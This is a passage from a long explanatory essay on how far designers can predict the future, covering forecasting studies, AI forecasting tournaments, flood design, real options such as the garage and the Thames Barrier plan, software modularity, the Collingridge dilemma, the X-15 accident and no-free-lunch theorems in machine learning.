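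The predictions were poor. The organisers scored them by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for being exactly right every time. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than from predicting the average (1 − √0.8), and a score of 0.05 means that it is about 2.5 per cent smaller.

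A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. Although the teams used a wide range of methods, their predictions were closer to one another than even the best were to the truth. The teams all tended to get the same families wrong, such as the few that had faced eviction.

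The task was easier than real forecasting in one way, because the teams could learn from other families' results at age 15. But a few thousand families is a small sample for modern machine learning, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, so richer data might have improved the predictions. The competition is strong evidence that the researchers' methods were not to blame, since so many teams tried different ones and failed on the same cases.

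Poor predictions about individuals can still add up to a good prediction about a group. If each of 10,000 families independently has a 5 per cent chance of eviction next year, a charity that provides emergency housing can expect about 500 families to need help, although nobody can say which ones. The number will be between 457 and 543 in 19 cases out of 20. A recession would make this estimate unreliable because it affects many families at once.

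### Experts, superforecasters and machines

Political and economic events are often just as hard to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s and eventually scored about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, on average, the experts did little better than if they had given every outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better. In a later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events five years ahead.

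Some people forecast much better over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Most questions had answers within a year. The researchers called the best 2 per cent of their volunteers superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

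Subjects that change slowly may be predictable further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Machines have recently caught up with skilled people on many short-range questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals clearly won in the second quarter of 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the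 event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professionals above the machines but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

The gap closed faster than that on some tests. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines.

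Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating usually make them more accurate. An AI system may also do well by copying prediction markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices testers had shown it. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares the recent tournament successes to exhibition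 results.

These tests also cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and according to the Hindustan Times article, competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over years. Matching superforecasters over a few months is weak evidence that AI can predict conditions forty years ahead, and superforecasters may not predict well over that period either.

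Designers also need conditional forecasts, such as how many people will move to a flood plain if the town builds an embankment. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to thought the systems were still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions.

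### Tomorrow's discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one kind of prediction was impossible on logical grounds, however good the forecaster. His argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
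3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step depends on the idea that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, and show that it was correct, would already have made it. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, this person has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. Popper applied the same reasoning to calculating machines, which cannot predict their own future results by scientific methods.

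This is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he couldn't have described all the manufacturing methods that would make this growth possible. A forecaster who has no proof of a mathematical conjecture can also estimate the probability that someone will prove it by 2040.

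People can predict a lot about what they will find from what they already know. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern in his periodic table to predict that an unknown metal would fill one of its gaps. He expected it to have an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of about 70 and a density of 5.9.

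Designers can also use physics to predict, with some confidence, what nobody will invent. An engineer can assume that no heat engine will ever exceed the efficiency limit Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824, because the assumption would be wrong only if some very well-tested physics were wrong too.

Estimates become much less reliable when success depends on an idea nobody has had. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's scepticism was reasonable given the methods he knew. He could hardly have allowed for one he had not thought of, except by being less confident in general.

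Popper's third step also needs a qualification, as he acknowledged. New knowledge prevents prediction only to the extent that the outcome depends on it. Future inventions may change the weight of the vehicles crossing a bridge next century, but they won't change the weight of the ice pressing on it. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. He was arguing against the belief that history as a whole follows a predictable course.

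### Possibilities missing from the list

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With risk, people know the probabilities, either from the symmetry of something like a die or from a long record of similar cases. Knight's example was a champagne producer who can't predict which bottles will burst, but can treat the loss as an ordinary cost because the proportion is so steady. Uncertainty applies when a case is too unusual to group with others, as when a manufacturer decides whether to build a factory for a new product. Knight thought profit was a reward for bearing uncertainty, since nobody could insure against it.

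Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed a different view, in which a probability describes how a person is willing to bet. On this view, if the manufacturer would accept some odds on the product's success, that success has a probability. This is a good reply to the claim that people can't put a number on an unusual event. But a figure of 2 per cent based on a million champagne bottles is a much better reason to leave out a safety device than one based on a hunch.

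Designers cannot estimate the probability of an outcome that nobody has thought of. Around 1930, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants. CFCs were much safer than ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. It is hard to see how a refrigerator designer in 1930 could have given this any probability. Planners use the term *deep uncertainty* when nobody can list or agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

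The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising beliefs when a new possibility appears, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones share out the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. Under reverse Bayesianism, a new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep the same odds relative to each other. With invented figures, the refrigerator designer's beliefs might change like this:

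| What the new gas will do | Before anyone thinks of ozone | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | 80% | 64% |
| Corrode the pipes | 15% | 12% |
| Make people ill | 5% | 4% |
| Damage the ozone layer | not listed | 20% |

The designer still considers "nothing harmful" sixteen times as likely as "make people ill". The rule determines how the old possibilities share the remaining 80 per cent, but it doesn't explain where the other 20 comes from. It also applies only after someone has thought of ozone, so it couldn't have helped the designer foresee the problem in 1930.

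In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø modelled people who suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete and give some probability to an unspecified surprise. A designer could base that probability on how often earlier lists left out something important. The estimate might justify a larger safety margin or a cautious first trial, but not a particular remedy such as an ozone filter, because choosing a remedy requires knowing what the danger is.

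Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that becoming aware of a new possibility can rightly change the odds among the old ones. CFCs reach the ozone layer because they are so chemically stable, and a stable gas is less likely to corrode pipes. A designer who thought of the danger to ozone for this reason should therefore find corrosion less likely than before, relative to "nothing harmful". A defender of the rule that the old odds stay unchanged can divide this into two steps, first adding the new possibility according to the rule and then treating the gas's stability as evidence. That works well enough here, but philosophers disagree about whether people can always separate becoming aware of something from learning something.

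### A flood without a date

Many designs don't require anyone to predict a particular event. An engineer designing a river embankment has to choose a *design flood*, the largest flood that the embankment must hold back, but doesn't need to know when the next great flood will come. Engineers often choose the flood that has a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, known as the hundred-year flood.

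To estimate the flood that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year, engineers take the largest flow in each year on record and fit a curve to these flows. Suppose the yearly maximum averages 1,000 cubic metres per second, with a standard deviation of 300. On a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly extremes, the probability that a year's largest flow stays below *q* is exp(−exp(−(*q* − 865)/234)). This reaches 99 per cent when *q* is about 1,940 cubic metres per second, which is the flow the embankment has to hold back.

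The name "hundred-year flood" makes an embankment built for one sound safer than it is. Such a flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or nearly 40 per cent. A town can use that figure to decide whether a higher embankment is worth the money, even though nobody can predict when a flood will come.

Now suppose a warmer climate makes every yearly maximum 15 per cent larger. A flow of at least 1,940 then has a 2.9 per cent chance of occurring in any year, so the hundred-year flood has become a 34-year flood. The chance of at least one in 50 years rises to 77 per cent. Even if the old measurements and the arithmetic were correct, the engineers were wrong to assume that future floods would follow the same distribution as past ones, an assumption hydrologists call *stationarity*.

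In 2008 Christopher Milly and colleagues argued in *Stationarity Is Dead*, a widely read article in *Science*, that climate change had made it unsafe to manage water on the general assumption that river flows will keep varying as they did in the past. Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 that engineers should give up that assumption only where they can describe the change in advance. Their caution is reasonable, because a few wet decades can look like a trend, and an engineer who extends a false trend may end up with a worse estimate than before. But an engineer who keeps the old estimate is also forecasting, by predicting no change, and that is difficult to defend on a river where there are good physical reasons to expect one.

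Physics can supply such reasons even when the record doesn't. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the heaviest downpours should generally become heavier. An estimate of extreme rainfall based on past records is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though the new design flood also depends on snow, soil and how much of the valley is paved. For large dams, engineers often use the biggest flood they consider physically plausible rather than a hundred-year flood, but warming can raise that limit too, because it depends partly on how much water the air can hold.

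In 1975, Lorenz distinguished between predicting the order in which weather will occur and predicting how its statistics would differ if, say, carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The embankment's designer needs to predict only the statistics, and the two-week limit on daily forecasts does not rule that out. But Lorenz warned that a formula that fits the data well "may become quite poor when extended beyond the range of the data". Some flood authorities therefore plan to raise their defences in stages as the evidence changes, instead of choosing one height for the whole century.

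## Can designers build in correction and flexibility instead of predicting?

Engineers can raise a flood wall in stages without first deciding what it will have to withstand. They also use devices that correct their own errors, structures with room for additions, and systems whose parts they can change separately. These methods reduce the need for prediction, but each still depends on some forecast. That forecast is easy to overlook because it is rarely about the event people worry about.

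### How many responses are enough?

A feedback device such as a thermostat acts on an error after it appears, so its designer doesn't need to know what will cause the error. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) worked out how many different responses a regulating device needs and called the result the *law of requisite variety*.

Suppose an autopilot has to hold a ship on one heading while the wind pushes the ship off by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 5. The autopilot measures the push and applies the best correction it has. The table shows the remaining error, in degrees, for four autopilots with different sets of corrections.

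| Push from the wind | Only 0 | 0 or 3 | 0, 2 or 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Different headings** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

If the autopilot has only one response, six different pushes from the wind leave the ship on six different headings. Two responses can reduce the number of headings to three, and three responses can reduce it to two. The autopilot needs six to hold a single heading in every wind. In general, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, as long as a given response leads to a different result for each disturbance.

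The designer has to know the range of winds the ship could meet, but not which one will blow on a given day. A push of 9 degrees would leave even the best of these autopilots 4 degrees off. The designer also has to know which way the ship turns when the rudder moves. If a fishing net jams the rudder, all the entries in the table are wrong.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* mentions an apparent counterexample to the law. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often, yet it copes with many different dangers and opportunities. Part of the explanation is that actions add up over time. A device that chooses between two actions ten times has 1,024 possible sequences. The bacterium also doesn't need a separate response to each danger, because moving away is a good response to most of them. That breaks the condition that one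 response gives a different result for each disturbance.

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) called the law a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss other ways to control a system. He has a point, because the arithmetic in the table can't be false, but whether a real ship or bacterium meets its condition is a question of fact. Buffering is one of the other ways to control a system, and *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes it as a separate term in its formula. For example, if a deeper keel made a push of 1 degree have the same effect as no push, 3 the same effect as 2, and 5 the same effect as 4, three responses would be enough to hold one heading.

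The table also leaves out time. Suppose a shower is 4°C too hot, the bather adjusts the tap every ten seconds, and the water takes twenty seconds to get from the tap to the bather. If each adjustment cancels the whole error the bather feels, the water will swing between 4°C too hot and 4°C too cold indefinitely, and after a minute it will be 4°C too hot again. If each adjustment cancels only a quarter of the error, the water will be within half a degree of the right temperature after a minute. To choose the strength of each correction, which engineers call its *gain*, the designer needs a rough idea of the delay. If the designer misjudges the delay, even a device with plenty of responses can still make matters worse.

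### A garage with strong columns

Feedback works where a device can act again every few seconds or minutes. A building can't change so easily, but its designer can pay for a feature that makes a later change cheaper. Engineers call this a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, because the owner has the right to make the change but doesn't have to.

*Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) values such an option for a multi-storey car park, in a case inspired by the Bluewater shopping centre in England. Each level holds 200 cars. Forecast demand is 750 cars at opening and about 1,700 by year 20. Each occupied space brings in $10,000 a year, and every space costs $2,000 a year to run. The land costs $3.6 million a year. Building costs start at $16,000 a space and rise by 10 per cent for each higher level. Future money is discounted at 12 per cent a year.

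If demand follows the forecast exactly, the best design for the garage has six levels and is worth $6.24 million after all costs. De Neufville and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which demand could be up to 50 per cent above or below the forecast and grew unevenly from year to year. The average value of the six-level garage fell to $2.87 million.

The average fell by more than half, even though high and low demand were equally likely, because a full garage can't take more cars. A garage with 1,200 spaces brings in $12 million in a year when demand is 1,200. If demand is equally likely to be 600 or 1,800, it brings in $6 million in the low case and still only $12 million in the high one, for an average of $9 million. The best design for the average forecast therefore may not perform best on average. In the simulations, a five-level garage averaged $2.94 million, slightly more than a six-level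 one.

The flexible design has four levels, with footings and columns strong enough to support additional levels. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| In millions of dollars | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, with strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial building cost | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Value in nearly the worst simulation | −24.68 | −12.62 |
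| Value in nearly the best simulation | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The stronger structure adds 5 per cent to the initial building cost, or about $0.69 million. De Neufville and colleagues put the value of the flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between the two averages. Compared with the five-level garage, the best fixed design, the gain is $2.18 million. Part of the gain comes from spending money later, and part from not building levels that nobody would use.

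These figures probably make the flexible garage look slightly better than it is. In the model, adding a fifth level later costs $4.26 million, the same as building it at the start, and the garage loses no income during construction. Real owners would probably have to close some spaces.

The designer still has to foresee a lot. The averages depend on assumed probabilities for demand. The columns help only if the owner later wants more floors of roughly the expected weight, and if two years of full parking are a good sign of future demand. They would be useless if the owner instead needed more land for a bus station. But the designer doesn't have to know how many people will want to park in year 12, which is much harder to predict.

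Some owners have used such options decades later. Portugal paid for extra strength in the bridge over the mouth of the Tagus, which opened in 1966, so that it could later carry a railway. Trains began crossing it in 1999. The original engineers had to anticipate a possible railway, but they left the stations and connections to people who knew where Lisbon had grown.

### London's walls and gates

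The garage calculation needs probabilities, and under deep uncertainty planners can't agree on any. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND proposed instead that planners test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. Planners can compare plans by *regret*, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. The table uses invented costs in billions of pounds, including flood damage.

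| Plan | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 2 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 15 | 11 |
| High wall | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |

The low wall on wide foundations is never the cheapest option, but its cost is always close to the lowest, and a planner can choose it without estimating how likely either rise is. The planner still has to choose which futures to include in the table, because a rise of 4 metres or a town council that failed to raise the wall in time might change the ranking.

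London has the best-known plan of this kind. Operators close the steel gates of the Thames Barrier when a high tide or storm surge threatens the city. The barrier's builders intended it to last until 2030. In 2012 the British government approved Thames Estuary 2100, a plan that covers the rest of the century. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres relative to the land by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

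The plan sets out possible sequences of work, often called *adaptive pathways*, and the conditions for moving from one step to the next. The first steps are to maintain and then raise the existing walls. After that, London can upgrade the barrier, build a new one further downstream, or set aside land to store flood water. Planners can change the dates and put off choosing between the later options until they know more.

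To decide when to act, the planners monitor ten indicators of change, from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The Environment Agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The agency's 2021 review found that the sea was rising faster than before and the flood defences were deteriorating faster.

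How often the gates close is one of the most important numbers. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* explains that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that the barrier exceeded the 50-closure limit for the first time in the winter of 2013–14. One stormy winter is weak evidence of a trend, but a reliable average takes years to establish.

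The planners therefore supplement counts of closures with Brand and Haigh's tool, which simulates many possible futures with different combinations of sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and improvements in forecasting. Partly because of its results, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising London's walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040, with the replacement due to operate by 2070. The 2012 plan had favoured two options for the barrier, but the agency kept all the options open after a new review found that their costs and benefits were now much closer.

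The latest review came after fifteen years, and the agency added a summary to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* collection in August 2026. That month the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site that relayed the report, said a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035.

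If building does take 30 years, a barrier that has to work by 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one that has to work by 2050 needed a decision by 2020. Insurance Business's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* concluded that the government may have to decide imminently. A faster project would leave more time. Repeated reviews did reveal the problem decades before the barrier reaches its limit, whereas a plan that fixed everything in 2012 would have included no routine way to detect it.

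The case also shows how much a staged plan has to predict. Suppose a wall is safe until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 18 centimetres during the work, so work has to start when the rise reaches 32 centimetres. At 12 millimetres a year, work has to start at 14 centimetres. If the rate doubles from 6 to 12 millimetres after the sea has already risen by 20 centimetres, the wall will be safe for only 25 more years, and its replacement will be five years late even if planners notice the change and start work at once. Whenever planners decide to wait, they are predicting how much the sea will rise over the time the next project will take, though they don't need to know its level in 2100.

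### Hiding what is likely to change

Software can be very expensive to change if many parts depend on one decision. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers limit this problem by listing the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change. They would then give each one its own module, a separate part of the program that hides the decision from the other parts.

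His example was a program that makes an index of titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has come first once, then sorts all the resulting versions alphabetically. The obvious way to divide the program is by steps, with one module to read the titles, one to rotate them, one to sort them and one to print them. But all of these modules then depend on how the computer stores the text. If a programmer later changes the storage to save memory, they have to change every module.

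In Parnas's version, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get a particular letter of a particular word. They don't depend on where the letter is or how the computer has packed it, so a programmer can change the storage by rewriting one module. The benefit is much like the one in Alexander's model of the lights, where problems are quicker to fix when few of them affect one another.

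The method still requires a guess about what will change. Part of Parnas's answer to this objection is that the guess can be vague. The programmer has to suspect that the storage may change, but doesn't have to know what will replace it. Designing this way requires less foresight, and it would have saved many companies money before the year 2000. Programs written decades earlier often stored years as two digits, so they couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. If a single module handled all the dates, programmers could correct it and test the result, but otherwise they had to search the entire program for dates.

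The objection is stronger when a change affects several modules at once. Suppose a new law requires the indexing program to hide some words from some readers. The storage module would have to record who may see each word, the rotating and sorting modules would have to keep those records attached, and the printing module would have to check who is reading. Dividing the program so that storage is easy to change does little to make secrecy easier to add. Similarly, the evolved circuits adapted quickly to new tasks only when those tasks divided the inputs into the same pairs as earlier tasks.

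Programmers can overdo this kind of preparation. In the late 1990s, Kent Beck, Ron Jeffries and others developed a method called Extreme Programming. One of its rules, "You aren't gonna need it", means that programmers should add a feature when they need it, not when they expect to need it. A feature for an imagined need takes time to write, delays more useful work and makes the program harder to understand. When the need does arrive, it may differ from what the programmer imagined.

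This rule is mostly compatible with Parnas's advice, though it sounds like the opposite. The programmer Martin Fowler argued in 2015 that it applies to features for presumed needs, not to work that keeps the program easy to change. On that reading, a programmer should keep date handling in one module but shouldn't write code for the Mayan calendar until a customer asks for it. The rule also depends on programs being fairly easy to change later, which is why Extreme Programming relies so heavily on automatic tests that catch mistakes when someone alters old code. The rule would be bad advice for the garage, because its owner can't easily strengthen the lower columns once there are cars and floors above them.

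### Too early to know and too late to change

Flexibility helps only if people learn what is wrong while they can still do something about it. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often learn this too late. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. This problem is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

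One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could have imposed almost any rules on such a small industry, but they had little idea of the traffic jams, smog and sprawling suburbs to come. By the time those effects became clear, millions of people had jobs, homes and shops they could reach only by car.

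Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect and reverse cheaply, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He was therefore suspicious of technologies that come in very large units and take a long time to build, such as nuclear power stations. A country that orders a single giant plant may learn that it was a mistake only when it is nearly complete. If it orders ten small plants over ten years instead, it can cancel the last five.

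Critics reply that people often do foresee the harm and fail to act. Thomas Midgley discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. By 1925, public health experts, including Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, had warned that leaded petrol could poison the public. Companies went on selling it for decades, and Algeria, the last country to stop using it in cars, did so only in 2021. Better foresight wouldn't have helped much, because experts had already given the warning and manufacturers had a strong reason to play it down.

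CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma much better, since nobody in 1930 had considered their effect on the ozone layer. They fit the second half poorly, because governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and most of the world stopped making CFCs within about twenty-five years. This was possible partly because only a few companies made them, and those companies could sell substitutes. The difficulty the dilemma describes is common, but its severity depends on the technology and on who would lose money from a change. Designers can sometimes foresee how hard it would be to withdraw a product even when they can't foresee the harm it will do.

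### An aircraft that adjusted itself

Mechanisms that adapt automatically seem to avoid the slow decisions that Collingridge worried about, but they still depend on assumptions, as a fatal accident in 1967 showed.

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from fairly dense air to the edge of space and back in a few minutes. In dense air, a small movement of the tail surfaces turned it sharply, while in very thin air the same movement did almost nothing. A control system with a fixed gain would therefore be too strong in some parts of the flight or too weak in others. Engineers usually worked out in advance how the gain should vary with speed and height.

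One of the three X-15s had a Honeywell system, the MH-96, that set its own gain. It raised the gain until the tail surfaces just began to oscillate, as the shower's temperature did when the bather corrected too strongly, and then reduced it slightly. So its designers didn't have to predict the air's density or its effect on the controls at each moment. The system worked on most of the aircraft's flights.

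On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams took this X-15 to about 81 kilometres. An electric motor in an onboard experiment had disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems and made the controls less effective. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel. Adams apparently misread an instrument and turned it further, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving steeply.

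The air was getting denser quickly, so the gain had to come down. But the MH-96 had begun a large oscillation that prevented it from reducing the gain. The nose pitched up and down more and more violently until the aircraft broke up at about 19 kilometres, killing Adams.

The accident board blamed the loss of control mainly on distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The adaptive system didn't start the emergency, but it probably prevented Adams from saving the aircraft after he had stopped the spin. Its method assumed that an oscillation would be small, that reducing the gain would stop it in time, and that the tail surfaces, which had a maximum speed, would move as fast as the system commanded. The system had been designed to deal with changing air, but these assumptions failed in the violent dive out of the spin.

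In 2010 Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky revisited the accident with computer simulations. They found that a more modern adaptive controller, designed with a mathematical proof of stability, performed better than a model of the MH-96. That is a good reason to prefer the newer design, but its proof also depends on conditions, such as how the unknown quantities enter the equations, and an engineer has to judge in advance whether a real flight will meet them.

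### When flexibility isn't worth paying for

Flexibility can also waste money. A course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare compares three ways to build a bridge. Suppose a bridge with one deck costs $100 million, one with two decks costs $160 million, and one with a single deck strong enough to support a second costs $110 million. Adding the second deck to the strengthened bridge would cost another $60 million, while a city with the ordinary one-deck bridge would have to spend $200 million on a new crossing.

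If the city needs the second deck in 20 years, the extra strength will save it $140 million. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that saving is worth about $53 million today, so spending $10 million on the extra strength is worthwhile if the chance of needing the deck is more than about 19 per cent. At 12 per cent, the rate in the garage example, the saving is worth only about $14.5 million today, and the chance has to be more than about 69 per cent. Options that won't be used for a long time are therefore hard to justify, even when the eventual saving is large.

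Flexibility is also a poor choice when the future is fairly certain. If the city knows it will need the second deck next year, building both decks at once costs $160 million, while strengthening the bridge now and adding the deck later costs about $167 million. If it knows it will never need a second deck, an ordinary bridge is cheapest.

The calculation assumes that someone will use the option. A later owner may not know that the columns are strong, or a council may allow houses on the land where the next flood barrier was supposed to go. Keeping an option open can therefore cost something every year, in inspections, records or land that nobody can build on. Planners who leave out these costs will buy too much flexibility. They will also buy the wrong kind if they consider only how much a system can change and not which changes its users are likely to need.

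## What must the designer of a learning system assume in advance?

A learning system seems to have the most general kind of flexibility. The designer of a garage has to guess that its owner may want more floors. By contrast, the designer of a spam filter collects emails that people have marked as spam or wanted, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the marks, so the designer doesn't have to list the tricks spammers will try.

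Engineers call these emails *training data* and the marks *labels*. They usually keep some labelled emails back as *test data*, because a filter that memorised its training emails would score perfectly on them and be useless on new ones. *Generalisation* means doing well on cases outside the training data. A good test score is evidence that a filter generalises, but only to emails like those in the test. If the training and test data both come from last year's mail, the score can't show how the filter will do on next year's.

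### Data alone can't settle the next case

In the eighteenth century, Hume raised what is now called the problem of induction. He asked what reason we have to think that the next loaf of bread will nourish us, as bread always has. Logic doesn't give us one, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks the same and poisons us. Our past experience with bread is a reason only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past, and that assumption is what we need to justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, connect the point about logic to mathematical results about machines. Nobody can prove by pure reasoning that a given learning method will do well, because there are always possible situations in which it does badly.

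The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a simple version of the argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Suppose a learner starts with every possible rule for sorting emails, discards the rules that disagree with the training data, and lets the rest vote on a new email. The vote will always be a tie, because for each remaining rule that labels the new email spam, there is another that differs only in labeling that email wanted. The learner can therefore repeat the labels it has received but can't extend them to other emails.

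A *prior assumption*, also called an inductive bias, is whatever leads a learner to choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. It may limit which rules the learner considers, or make it prefer some rules to others. Mitchell suggested several legitimate sources for this assumption, including facts about the subject, the intended use of the rule and a preference for simplicity. To draw on the first two, a designer would have to know something about the conditions of use.

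### Eight bowls of porridge

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the *no-free-lunch theorems* with porridge. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. The training data covers six kinds, none of them tasty. That leaves two untried kinds, A and B, and four ways to label them as tasty or not. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on A and B for three learners.

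| The truth about A and B | Predicts neither is tasty | Predicts both are tasty | Predicts only A is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Only A is tasty | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only B is tasty | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Averaged over the four possible ways to label the next two bowls, every learner is right half the time, whatever labels the first six had. If those six were all bad, a learner that predicts two more bad bowls does no better than one that predicts two good ones, though the first prediction seems sensible and the second perverse.

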